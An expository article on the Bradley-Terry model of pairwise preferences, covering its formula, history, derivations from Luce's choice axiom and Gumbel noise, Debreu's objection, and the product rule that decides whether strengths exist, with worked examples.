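# The Bradley-Terry model and the conditions under which pairwise preferences fit it

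## What the Bradley-Terry model says

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two things at a time. It gives each thing a positive number, its strength, and sets the chance that one beats another equal to its share of their combined strength. A player of strength 3 who meets a player of strength 1 should win three games in four. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses that include wine tasting, university rankings, journal citations and animal behaviour. Developers of language models fit the formula to people's choices between two answers to train a reward model, a function that scores answers. Most users have the choices and use the formula to estimate the strengths. This works well if the choices have the structure that the formula requires, but many sets of choices lack it.

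### Why people compare instead of rating

Ralph Bradley, one of the two statisticians the model is named after, came to the subject through food tasting. Taste, smell and colour have no natural measuring scale. Bradley explained in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that people judge them more easily when they have few samples in front of them and their senses are not tired. Comparing samples in pairs keeps the number at each comparison as low as possible.

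Ratings are also poorly calibrated. One judge may give a 7 to an option that another would give a 5, and the same judge may grow stricter over an afternoon. A judge who marks everything down still prefers the same option, because both ratings drop.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference between comparing items and scoring them in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 subjects either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. Shah and colleagues then turned the numerical answers into comparisons, by checking which of two successive answers was larger, and counted errors in both groups. Direct comparison gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, but the margins varied widely. For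 distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparison and 46% for numerical answers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For advertising taglines, which have no right answer, "error" meant disagreement between answers, and the rates were 29% and 31%. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by first rating each and then checking which rating is higher.

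Experts show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen specialists both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Each specialist made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, which could have explained the gap, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons when people judged how well captions matched images, though with only eight raters.

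One comparison carries a single bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues therefore advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons if they are accurate enough to make up for the lost detail. Comparisons also put options in order without showing how good any of them is. To place their results on a scale from 1 to 5, Zhao and colleagues had to go back to the ratings, using paintings on which the specialists closely agreed.

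### From choices to a preference table

The things being compared are *options*. The *preference probability* p(a,b) is the probability that option a wins when someone compares it with option b. The basic model leaves out ties, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. The preference probabilities for all compared pairs make up the *preference table*.

The probability p(a,b) can arise in two ways. One person may choose a on some occasions and b on others. Or each member of a group may have a fixed preference, in which case p(a,b) is the chance that a randomly drawn member prefers a to b. The list of the members' preferences is the group's *preference profile*, and we can compute the table of probabilities from it by counting how many members prefer a to b for each pair.

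Suppose fifteen people each rank three options, a, b and c, from best to worst. Eight rank them a, b, c; two rank them a, c, b; two rank them b, a, c; and three rank them c, b, a. Ten of the fifteen put a above b, ten put b above c, and twelve put a above c. The table below also gives the *odds* of each preference, which are p(a,b)/p(b,a) for a over b, and their natural logarithm, the *log-odds*.

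| Preference | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 10/15 = 2/3 | 2 | 0.693 |
| b over c | 10/15 = 2/3 | 2 | 0.693 |
| a over c | 12/15 = 4/5 | 4 | 1.386 |

Reducing people's orders to a table of pairwise counts loses information. Suppose five people have the order a, b, c; another five have a, c, b; two have b, a, c; and three have b, c, a. This second group produces the same table as the one above, although nobody in it puts c first and three people in the first group do. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the table, so it gives the same fit for both groups.

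### The formula in its two forms

The model gives each option a a strength s_a, greater than zero, and states that

p(a,b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b).

If a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1, then p(a,b) = 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, p(b,c) = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and p(a,c) = 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. These match the table of the fifteen people. Dividing p(a,b) by p(b,a) cancels the sum s_a + s_b, so the odds of a over b are s_a/s_b. In this example, the odds are 2 for a over b, 2 for b over c and 4 for a over c.

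With only two options, the formula can fit any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, using strengths of p and 1 − p. Bradley described the model as a heuristic extension of this two-option case. With three or more options, the model is more restrictive because each option must have the same strength in every comparison. For example, the strength of 4 that gives the right odds for a against b must also give the right odds for a against c.

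The second form replaces each strength by its natural logarithm, the *score* r_a = ln s_a. Divide the top and bottom of the first formula by s_a, and it becomes 1/(1 + s_b/s_a). Since s_b/s_a equals e raised to the power −(r_a − r_b), this is

p(a,b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 1/2 at 0, values close to 1 for large positive numbers, and values close to 0 for large negative numbers. In the example the scores are 1.386, 0.693 and 0. The difference between a and b is 0.693, and σ(0.693) = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The difference between a and c is 1.386, and σ(1.386) = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

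So the score difference is the log-odds. Adding a fixed amount to an option's score multiplies its strength by a fixed factor, but its probability of being preferred doesn't change by a fixed amount or factor. A score lead of 0.693 raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3, increasing the lead by the same amount again raises it to 4/5, and a third increase raises it to 8/9. The probability never reaches 1, however large the lead.

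### What the numbers leave open

Multiplying the strengths 4, 2 and 1 by ten leaves all three pairwise probabilities unchanged because the factor cancels. For example, the probability that a beats b becomes 40/(40 + 20), which is still 2/3. Multiplying every strength by k adds ln k to every score, so the differences between scores stay the same. Comparison data therefore cannot be used to distinguish one scaling of the strengths from another.

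Users therefore fix the scale by convention. Bradley made the strengths sum to 1, which turns the example into 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Another common choice makes the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), which gives a, b and c scores of 0.693, 0 and −0.693. The zero for b means that b is at the average of these three scores, not that it is worthless or mediocre by any outside standard. Only ratios of strengths and differences of scores have meaning in the model. For the same reason, scores from two sets of options that nobody has compared with each other have no common zero, so an option in one set may score higher than a better option in the other.

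Multiplying the *scores* by a positive factor, however, changes the probabilities but not the order of the options, unless the formula divides the difference in scores by the same factor. For example, doubling the scores squares the strengths, which become 16, 4 and 1, and raises p(a,b) from 2/3 to 4/5.

The model limits how the probabilities for different pairs can vary. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could have any probability, but the model has only n − 1 adjustable numbers because one strength sets the scale. Three options have three probabilities and two adjustable numbers. For the fifty paintings in each category of the study by Zhao and colleagues, the model would have to fit 1,225 probabilities with 49 numbers. Fang and colleagues describe this as trading expressive power for parsimony.

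### Where the formula came from

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, published the formula in a paper on chess tournaments that later authors date to 1928 or 1929. He wanted to rank players who had not all met equally often by their *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). As an example, he calculated strengths for the New York tournament of 1924, scaling them to sum to 100. Emanuel Lasker, the former world champion who had won that tournament, wrote to him in 1929 that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, using the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and the two models give very similar results in practice.

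The subject then received little attention for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same formula in 1952, with a small example comparing roast pork from pigs on different diets. Lester Ford also arrived at it independently in 1957. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from a general assumption about choice, now called Luce's choice axiom, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

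Chess players still use this model in Arpad Elo's rating system, which American chess adopted in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation in the early 1970s. In its usual logistic form, the system sets p(a,b) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_a − R_b)/400)), where R is the rating. An Elo rating is thus a score in different units, with 400 points corresponding to odds of 10 to 1 and about 120 points to odds of 2 to 1. If c's rating is set at 1500, which is also a convention, b's is about 1620 and a's about 1741.

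### Three separate questions about strengths

A preference table is *embeddable* if some set of finite strengths reproduces it exactly, and a profile is embeddable if its table is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the same property as being representable by a Bradley-Terry model. The profile of the fifteen people is embeddable, because strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce its table. A table in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, is not embeddable, because a would have to be stronger than b, b stronger than c, and c stronger than a. Unanimity also rules out an exact fit, since finite positive strengths never give a probability of 0 or 1.

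A set of strengths can reproduce the preference probabilities exactly if and only if those probabilities satisfy a condition called the product rule. People often confuse the product rule with two other conditions.

The available data may not determine the strengths, even if the underlying preferences fit the model exactly. Bradley analysed a taste test of four versions of a product in which nobody had compared the third version with the fourth. Both had been compared with the first and second, and those 372 comparisons were enough to fit strengths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These strengths imply that the third version should beat the fourth about 62% of the time. If the first two versions had been compared only with each other, and the last two likewise, the data could not have determined all four strengths, because multiplying both strengths in one pair by ten would not have changed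 the predicted result of any comparison in the data.

The strengths also may not measure how much people value each option, because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. If nine judges in ten find a slightly nicer than b, the odds are 9 to 1, and they would still be 9 to 1 if those nine judges found b unbearable. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two language models. Model B wins on two prompts out of three, but model A corrects a critical medical error on the third, and people who can express how much they care value A far more overall.

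Even as a summary of taste, a strength can mislead when judges differ. In Bradley and Terry's pork example, two judges each compared three diets, five times per pair. The first judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven of ten, more than any other. The pooled data give the first diet the lowest strength, 0.248, and the second diet the highest, 0.427. The pooled order therefore puts the second judge's favourite last, and it ranks the second diet above the third although the first judge chose them equally often.

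## Assumptions that lead to the formula

Zermelo proposed the Bradley-Terry formula without deriving it. Hamilton and colleagues have collected more than twenty later derivations, from settings as different as sudden-death play-offs and statistical physics. Three of them cover the main kinds of premise. Luce started from a rule linking choices from small sets to choices from large ones, Thurstone's followers from noise in people's judgments, and Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber from the idea that win counts should be enough to estimate strengths. Each derivation gives conditions that are sufficient for the formula to hold but not necessary.

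### Luce's choice axiom

Luce considered choices from sets of any size. Write p_S(a) for the probability that someone who may take one option from the set S takes a. Let T be the full set of options and S any smaller set within it. Luce's *choice axiom* is

p_T(a) = p_S(a) × p_T(S) for every a in S,

where p_T(S) is the probability that the choice from T falls somewhere in S. So taking a from the whole menu is exactly as likely as first narrowing the menu to S and then taking a from S. Luce defended this for simple decisions. He accepted that in a complex choice the outcome probably depends on how the person narrows the menu.

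*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that the axiom holds if and only if the odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever else is on the menu. This condition, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is easier to judge than the axiom itself. Kenneth Arrow's better-known condition of the same name concerns choices without probabilities.

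Deriving the strengths takes one more premise, *positivity*: in every pair, each option has some chance of winning. Let s_a be p_T(a), the probability of taking a from the full set. Dividing both sides of the axiom by p_T(S) gives

p_S(a) = s_a / (sum of the strengths of all options in S).

If S contains only a and b, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a person facing all three options chooses a, b or c with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Removing c raises the probability of a to (4/7)/(6/7) = 2/3, the value in the preference table.

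Without positivity, the axiom still leads to something close to the formula. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the person acts as if they first discard any option that another always beats, and then choose among the rest according to their strengths.

Luce's axiom applies to choices from sets of any size, not just pairs. Ten options form 45 pairs but 1,013 sets of two or more, and according to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, experimenters often cannot collect choices from all the sets that Luce's result requires. Pairwise data can test only what the axiom implies for pairs, which is that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C.

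### Gumbel noise and the race between clocks

Thurstone's 1927 theory concerns what happens when someone makes a comparison. Each option has a fixed score, but the person perceives it with some random error, so the value of a at that moment is r_a + ε_a, where ε_a is the noise. The person picks the option with the higher momentary value. Option a therefore beats b when

ε_b − ε_a < r_a − r_b.

The preference probability depends on the difference between the two scores and on the distribution of the difference between the two noises. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves a result from 1957. If the noises are independent and follow the same distribution, the model matches Bradley-Terry for pairs exactly when the difference between the two noises has a logistic distribution.

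*Gumbel noise*, also called double exponential noise, has this property. The probability that it is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its upper tail is longer than its lower tail, and its standard deviation is about 1.28.

To see why the difference is logistic, write x for r_a − r_b and suppose that a's noise happens to equal t. Then a wins if b's noise is below t + x, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+x))). Averaging this over all values of t, weighted by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), gives

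p(a,b) = ∫ exp(−e^(−(t+x))) e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) dt, over all t.

Now substitute y = e^(−t). The integral becomes

p(a,b) = ∫ exp(−y(1 + e^(−x))) dy, from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is σ(r_a − r_b), the second form of the Bradley-Terry formula.

The substitution also has an intuitive interpretation in terms of waiting times. If ε is Gumbel noise, e^(−ε) has an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. Likewise, e^(−(r_a + ε_a)) is a waiting time with an average of 1/s_a, and the item with the highest value has the shortest wait.

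Suppose each option has a clock that rings at random, and a person chooses the option whose clock rings first. On average, a's clock rings four times an hour, b's twice and c's once. The clocks of a and b together ring six times an hour on average, and four of those six rings come from a, so a is chosen over b with probability 4/6. With all three clocks running, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, as the choice axiom requires. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley proved in the 1960s that Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom for sets of every size.

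The noise also sets the unit in which the model measures scores. Halving a judge's noise while keeping the scores the same would change the choice probabilities exactly as doubling every score difference would. A large fitted difference can therefore mean a strong preference or a consistent judge.

### Thurstone's normal noise and Yellott's theorem

Thurstone assumed normal noise. The difference between two normal noises is also normal, so his model uses the normal curve. He chose this distribution tentatively and suggested trying others to see which best fitted the data.

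There may be a psychological reason to choose between normal and Gumbel noise. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, who treated a sensation as the result of many small independent stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution is close to normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest stimulus, its distribution is close to Gumbel for many common distributions of the stimuli, which leads to Bradley-Terry. Nobody can observe these stimuli in a taste test, so the argument makes Gumbel noise plausible but doesn't show that people have it.

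Yellott asked which noise distributions satisfy the choice axiom. He assumed that the noises of different options are independent and have the same distribution, and that the preference probability rises continuously with the score difference. For choices between pairs, he found that Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom, but so do other distributions whose differences are logistic. The example he cites has a formula at least a page long, and he thought nobody would be tempted to use it in a theory of choice. If the axiom must also hold for choices from sets of three, only Gumbel noise satisfies it.

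A perfect Bradley-Terry fit to pairwise choices therefore does not prove that the noise is Gumbel or show how people would choose from three options.

Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from a weaker condition than the choice axiom. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk. If they chose from ten identical copies of each instead, it seems reasonable that the total probability of taking a coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that within his class of models, this holds for every number of copies only if the noise is Gumbel. If the noise were bounded instead, adding copies would make it more likely that each drink had at least one copy with noise near the upper limit. With enough copies, the person would almost always choose the drink with the highest score.

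These results depend on the noises being independent. Suppose a good mood raises the value of every option by the same random amount. That amount cancels in every comparison, so the choices stay the same even though the noises are now correlated. Yellott concluded that without independence, nobody could identify the noise distribution from choices.

### Win totals and maximum entropy

Bühlmann and Huber derived the formula in 1963 without referring to what goes on in a person's mind. They assumed that the results of different comparisons are independent given the strengths. They also assumed that the win totals are a *sufficient statistic* for the strengths, meaning that for a fixed schedule of comparisons, the detailed results give no information about the strengths beyond what the win totals give.

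Suppose the results include a win for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a. Reversing all three takes one win from each option and gives one back, so the win totals stay the same. If the totals carry all the information, the original results and the reversed ones must be equally probable:

p(a,b) × p(b,c) × p(c,a) = p(b,a) × p(c,b) × p(a,c).

In the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45 and the right side is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45. If p(a,c) were 2/3 instead of 4/5, the two sides would be 4/27 and 2/27. The direction of the cycle would then provide evidence missing from the win totals. If the two sides are equal for every three options, strengths are guaranteed to exist.

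Conversely, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that, for a given schedule and set of strengths, the probability of a tournament's results depends only on each competitor's win total. Under the formula, each result has a probability equal to the winner's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and the probability of all the results together is the product of these fractions. The schedule alone determines which sums appear in the denominator, and the numerator contains each competitor's strength once for every win.

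The model therefore gives the same strength to two players who have faced the same opponents equally often and have the same number of wins, even if one beat the champion and lost to the weakest player while the other did the reverse. Many sports fans would give more credit for the win over the champion, but anyone who does rejects Bühlmann and Huber's premise. *Pairwise Comparison and Ranking* (Huber, 1963) gives a separate argument for counting wins. It shows that, for some classes of models, ranking by win totals gives the best protection against the worst case.

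The formula can also be derived from win totals by maximizing *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of one comparison is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option wins. It is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as the result becomes certain. Among the preference tables in which each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number, the method picks the one with the highest total entropy, on the principle that a model should add as few assumptions as possible to the data.

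Suppose the fifteen people from the previous section each compare all three pairs. Option a wins 22 comparisons, b wins 15 and c wins 8. Many preference tables have these totals, including the three below. The last column gives the total entropy of one comparison of each pair.

| a over b | b over c | a over c | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/15 | 9/15 | 13/15 | 1.739 |
| 10/15 | 10/15 | 12/15 | 1.773 |
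| 11/15 | 11/15 | 11/15 | 1.740 |

Moving down the table adds the same small amount to p(a,b) and p(b,c) and subtracts it from p(a,c), which leaves the expected wins unchanged. As one probability increases, the entropy changes at a rate equal to minus that probability's log-odds. The total entropy therefore peaks where the log-odds of a over b plus those of b over c equal the log-odds of a over c. This happens in the middle row, where 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386, and strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce that row exactly.

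The requirement about expected wins is open to dispute. The mathematician Thomas Jech defended it by asking, in effect, how anyone could claim from the results alone that a team should have won more games than it did. Hamilton and colleagues reply that a small number of games can misrepresent a team's strength. Maximum entropy alone doesn't lead to Bradley-Terry either, because Joe shows in *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons* that Thurstone's normal model is also a maximum-entropy model. The calculation above has only one solution, so the normal model must come from a different constraint or a different measure of entropy.

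### Debreu's objection

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gerard Debreu illustrated an objection to it with three recordings: a Debussy quartet and two versions of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener has no preference between the two Beethoven recordings and picks the Debussy over either one with probability 3/5. Strengths of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven fit these choices.

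With one Beethoven recording on offer, the listener picks the Debussy with probability 3/5. With both on offer, the choice axiom reduces this to 3/7. So adding a second conductor's recording of the same symphony makes a listener who chose Debussy more often than Beethoven more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. It seems much more natural for the second recording to take its share from the first, leaving about 3/5 for the Debussy and 1/5 for each Beethoven. The axiom rules this out because it requires a new option to reduce the probability of every existing option by the same proportion.

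The objection applies to the choice axiom but not to the pairwise probabilities. Suppose the listener first decides between composers, choosing Debussy with probability 3/5, and then tosses a coin between conductors if both Beethoven recordings are available. Debussy is then chosen over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and each Beethoven recording is chosen over the other with probability 1/2. Bradley-Terry strengths of 3, 2 and 2 reproduce these probabilities exactly, even though the listener violates the axiom when all three recordings are available.

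Near-duplicates can also keep pairwise preferences from fitting the model if one is slightly better. Suppose the second Beethoven recording is the first with one wrong note corrected. The listener might prefer the corrected version 99 times in 100 and still choose the Debussy over either version with probability 3/5. No strengths can fit these preferences, because equal odds against the Debussy require the two versions to have equal strengths, and the listener would then prefer the corrected version only half the time.

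The weak premise is that the noise in each option's value is independent. A listener who feels like hearing Beethoven today values both Beethoven recordings more highly, so the noise in their values is correlated. Yellott's drinks example avoids this problem because it copies every option equally often, whereas Debreu's example copies only one. But if the noise is independent, anyone who accepts Yellott's condition for the drinks must also accept the choice axiom, including its answer for the recordings.

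Luce still defended the axiom in 1977, when he suggested that its greatest strength was perhaps as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard for rational choice. That defence doesn't help predict which recording people will buy.

### The Plackett-Luce model for full rankings

The choice axiom can also produce complete rankings. Take the first option from the full set, the second from what remains, and so on until no options are left. If each choice follows the strengths, the probability of the ranking a, b, c is

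s_a/(s_a + s_b + s_c) × s_b/(s_b + s_c).

This is the *Plackett-Luce model*. In the clock picture, the ranking is the order in which the clocks first ring. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking a, b, c has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 38.1%. The table below compares the model with the two groups of fifteen people from the previous section.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | First group | Second group |
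|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 38.1% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| a, c, b | 19.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| b, a, c | 22.9% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| b, c, a | 5.7% | 0% | 20.0% |
| c, a, b | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| c, b, a | 4.8% | 20.0% | 0% |

The strengths fit the pairs perfectly in all three columns, but they don't predict what either group would choose from all three options. Option c is the favourite of 14.3% of people under Plackett-Luce, 20% in the first group and nobody in the second. Anyone who uses pairwise strengths to predict first choices or whole rankings is also assuming the choice axiom.

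Under Plackett-Luce, the choice of the best option satisfies the choice axiom, but the choice of the worst may not. With these strengths, c comes last with probability 64/105 and b with probability 30/105, so the odds of c over b for last place are about 2.13. If only b and c are available, the odds are exactly 2, but the axiom requires them to be the same in both cases. Luce proved in 1959 that no model of Thurstone's kind can satisfy the axiom for both best and worst choices, except when every option is equally likely to win.

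### One person's noise and differences between people

When one person makes the same choice many times, these premises describe the person's inconsistency. Positivity means the person sometimes reverses each preference. Gumbel noise describes how an option's value varies from one occasion to the next, and independence means that whatever raises the value of option a today has no effect on the value of option b.

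When each member of a group has a fixed ranking, nobody is inconsistent, and the noise term represents how far a member's liking for an option departs from the group's typical liking. Independence then means that knowing someone is unusually fond of one of two Beethoven recordings gives no clue to whether they like the other, which is implausible for any real audience. Using the same noise distribution for every option assumes that people disagree equally about all of them, which would be false if one option divided the group and another was acceptable to everybody.

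Bühlmann and Huber assume that results are independent, and whether this holds depends on how the data are collected. If one person with a fixed ranking of three items compares all three pairs, the answers never form a cycle, whereas independent results with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 would form one with probability 8/45. Drawing a new person for each comparison makes the results independent, but people's tastes may still differ. Even if each person's choices fit the formula exactly, pooling people whose choices reflect different strengths for the items usually gives a table that no single set of strengths can reproduce.

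## The exact condition for strengths to exist

The same preference table can come from one person who chooses inconsistently or from a group whose members disagree. Whether strengths exist depends only on the table, so the same test works in both cases. The test consists of multiplying the odds for three options at a time and requires no fitting.

### The product rule and its proof

Write o(a,b) for the odds of a over b. A table satisfies the *product rule* if, for any three options a, b and c,

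o(a,b) × o(b,c) = o(a,c).

The table of the fifteen people satisfies it, since 2 × 2 = 4.

By the theorem, a table that covers every pair and contains no probability of 0 or 1 is embeddable if and only if every set of three options satisfies the product rule.

Strengths imply the rule. If they exist, o(a,b) = s_a/s_b and o(b,c) = s_b/s_c, so their product is s_a/s_c, which is o(a,c).

For the converse, Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016), in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L_1-testable*, construct the strengths. Pick any option r and give it a strength of 1. Give every other option x a strength equal to its odds against r:

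s_x = o(x,r).

These strengths are positive and finite because no probability is 0 or 1. They reproduce every comparison that involves r, since that is how we chose them. For any two other options x and y, the product rule gives

o(x,y) = o(x,r) × o(r,y) = s_x × (1/s_y) = s_x/s_y.

These are the odds that the Bradley-Terry formula requires, so the strengths reproduce the whole table.

For the fifteen people, if we set c's strength to 1, then a has strength 4 and b has strength 2, from their odds against c. The only comparison left to check is a against b. The strengths predict odds of 2, which matches the table.

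If p(a,c) is changed to 2/3, fixing c's strength at 1 gives both a and b a strength of 2. This predicts even odds between a and b, but the table has odds of 2. Fixing b at 1 instead gives strengths of 2 for a and 1/2 for c. These match the table for a against b but predict odds of 4 for a over c, where the table has 2. The choice of fixed option changes only the scale of the strengths in an embeddable table, but in any other table it determines which predictions are wrong.

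The statistician I. J. Good proposed the condition in 1955 as the transitivity of odds. Luce stated it in his 1959 book without naming it, and the psychologist William Estes seems to have coined the term "product rule" in 1960, according to *Cycle conditions for “Luce rationality”* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025).

Hamilton and colleagues retell Thomas Jech's argument for the product rule. Suppose two teams, a and c, can't play each other but can both play b. An indirect comparison counts as a win for a if a beats b and b beats c, and as a win for c if c beats b and b beats a. Otherwise it is undecided. With the probabilities of the fifteen people, a wins the indirect comparison with probability 4/9 and c wins it with probability 1/9, so the odds are 4, as the product rule requires. Jech called this the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton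 and colleagues find a little bold. The argument assumes that a direct match between a and c would have the same odds as the indirect comparison, which is false if, for example, c has a style that troubles a in particular.

### Equivalent forms of the rule

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c equal the log-odds of a over c. The scores then behave like heights. Each comparison gives the difference in height between two places, and the differences around any loop must add up to zero.

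Suppose a loop runs from a to b, then c, then d, and back to a. If the table includes a comparison of a with c, that comparison splits the loop into two triangles, one through a, b and c and the other through a, c and d. The triangles cross their shared side in opposite directions, so its log-odds cancel when the two triangles are added together. If the log-odds sum to zero around each triangle, they also sum to zero around the whole loop. When the table covers every pair, a loop of any length can be split into triangles this way, so checking triples is enough.

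When the odds are written as ratios of probabilities, the condition becomes the equality that followed from Bühlmann and Huber's premise about win totals, which is that a cycle of independent results is equally likely in either direction. Hamilton and colleagues note that other authors call this an *arbitrage-free* condition. The odds can be read as exchange rates. If one unit of a buys two of b, and one unit of b buys two of c, then one unit of a is worth four of c. If a direct exchange gave only two units of c for one of a, a trader could use two units of c to buy one of a, exchange it for two of b, and exchange those for four of c, doubling their money every round.

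Another form of the rule uses a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here, each state is one of the options. At each step, somebody compares the current option with another picked at random, and the preferred one becomes the next state.

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a holds the title 4/7 of the time in the long run, b 2/7 and c 1/7. In every 105 steps, the title passes on average ten times in each direction between a and b, six times between a and c, and five times between b and c. A Markov chain with this balance is *reversible*, which means that nobody could tell from a long record of the title changes whether it ran forwards or backwards.

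The balance fails if a is preferred to b, b to c, and a to c, each with probability 2/3. The table below gives the average number of title changes in 60 steps.

| Pair | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 6 |
| b and c | 3 | 4 |
| a and c | 5 | 4 |

The title now makes one extra trip from a to c to b and back to a in every 60 steps. The shares of time are 1/2 for a, 3/10 for b and 1/5 for c. These shares still add up to 1 and rank the options, but as strengths they would predict that a beats b with probability 5/8, not 2/3.

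Andrey Kolmogorov showed in 1936 that such a chain is reversible exactly when, for every cycle, the product of the probabilities is the same in both directions. *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (2020) points out that Kolmogorov's criterion and Luce's product rule are the same condition. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), Makur and Singh prove that a table is embeddable if and only if its chain is reversible, even if some pairs are missing. Their chain moves more slowly than the one above but has the same long-run shares. Georgakopoulos and Tyros use a chain that moves towards losers instead of winners, so its long-run shares are inversely proportional to the strengths.

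PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, also uses the long-run behaviour of a Markov chain. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) shows that the PageRank and Bradley-Terry rankings agree when the chain is reversible. But PageRank normally includes occasional jumps to a random page, which make the chain irreversible, so this result no longer applies.

### How many equations the table must satisfy

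A full table has n(n − 1)/2 probabilities and the model has n − 1 adjustable strengths, so the table must satisfy (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent equations, the difference between the two. The product rule gives one equation for every triple, and with more than three options there are more triples than independent equations.

| Options | Pairs | Adjustable strengths | Independent equations | Triples |
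|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 1,176 | 19,600 |

Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the product rule for the triples that contain one fixed option, r. There are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of these triples, one for each pair of the other options. Checking them is enough because the proof of the theorem uses the product rule only for triples that contain r.

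Suppose a fourth option, d, joins the fifteen people's table, with odds of 12 for a over d, 6 for b over d and 3 for c over d. Take b as the fixed option. The three triples that contain it all satisfy the rule:

- a, b and c: 2 × 2 = 4
- a, b and d: 2 × 6 = 12
- b, c and d: 2 × 3 = 6

The remaining triple is a, c and d. We can replace the odds in it by going through b:

o(a,c) × o(c,d) = o(a,b) × o(b,c) × o(c,b) × o(b,d) = o(a,b) × o(b,d) = o(a,d).

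The middle two factors cancel because o(c,b) is 1/o(b,c). So the fourth equation, 4 × 3 = 12, follows from the other three. The strengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1/3.

With four options, checking any three of the four triples is enough, because any three have an option in common. With ten options, it matters which triples we check. The 36 triples that contain option a are enough, but the 84 that omit it are not, because none of them includes a's results. All 84 could satisfy the rule even if no strength for a fitted its results against the other nine options.

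The redundant equations can still help locate an error. Suppose someone changes a single probability in an embeddable table of ten options, say for x against y. This breaks the rule only in the eight triples that contain both x and y, so checking all 120 triples identifies the pair. Checking only the triples that contain a fixed option other than x and y finds one triple that breaks the rule. Changing any one of that triple's three probabilities could make it satisfy the rule again. For example, if the probabilities p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are all 2/3, raising p(a,c) to 4/5 restores the rule, but so does lowering either p(a,b) or p(b,c) to 1/2.

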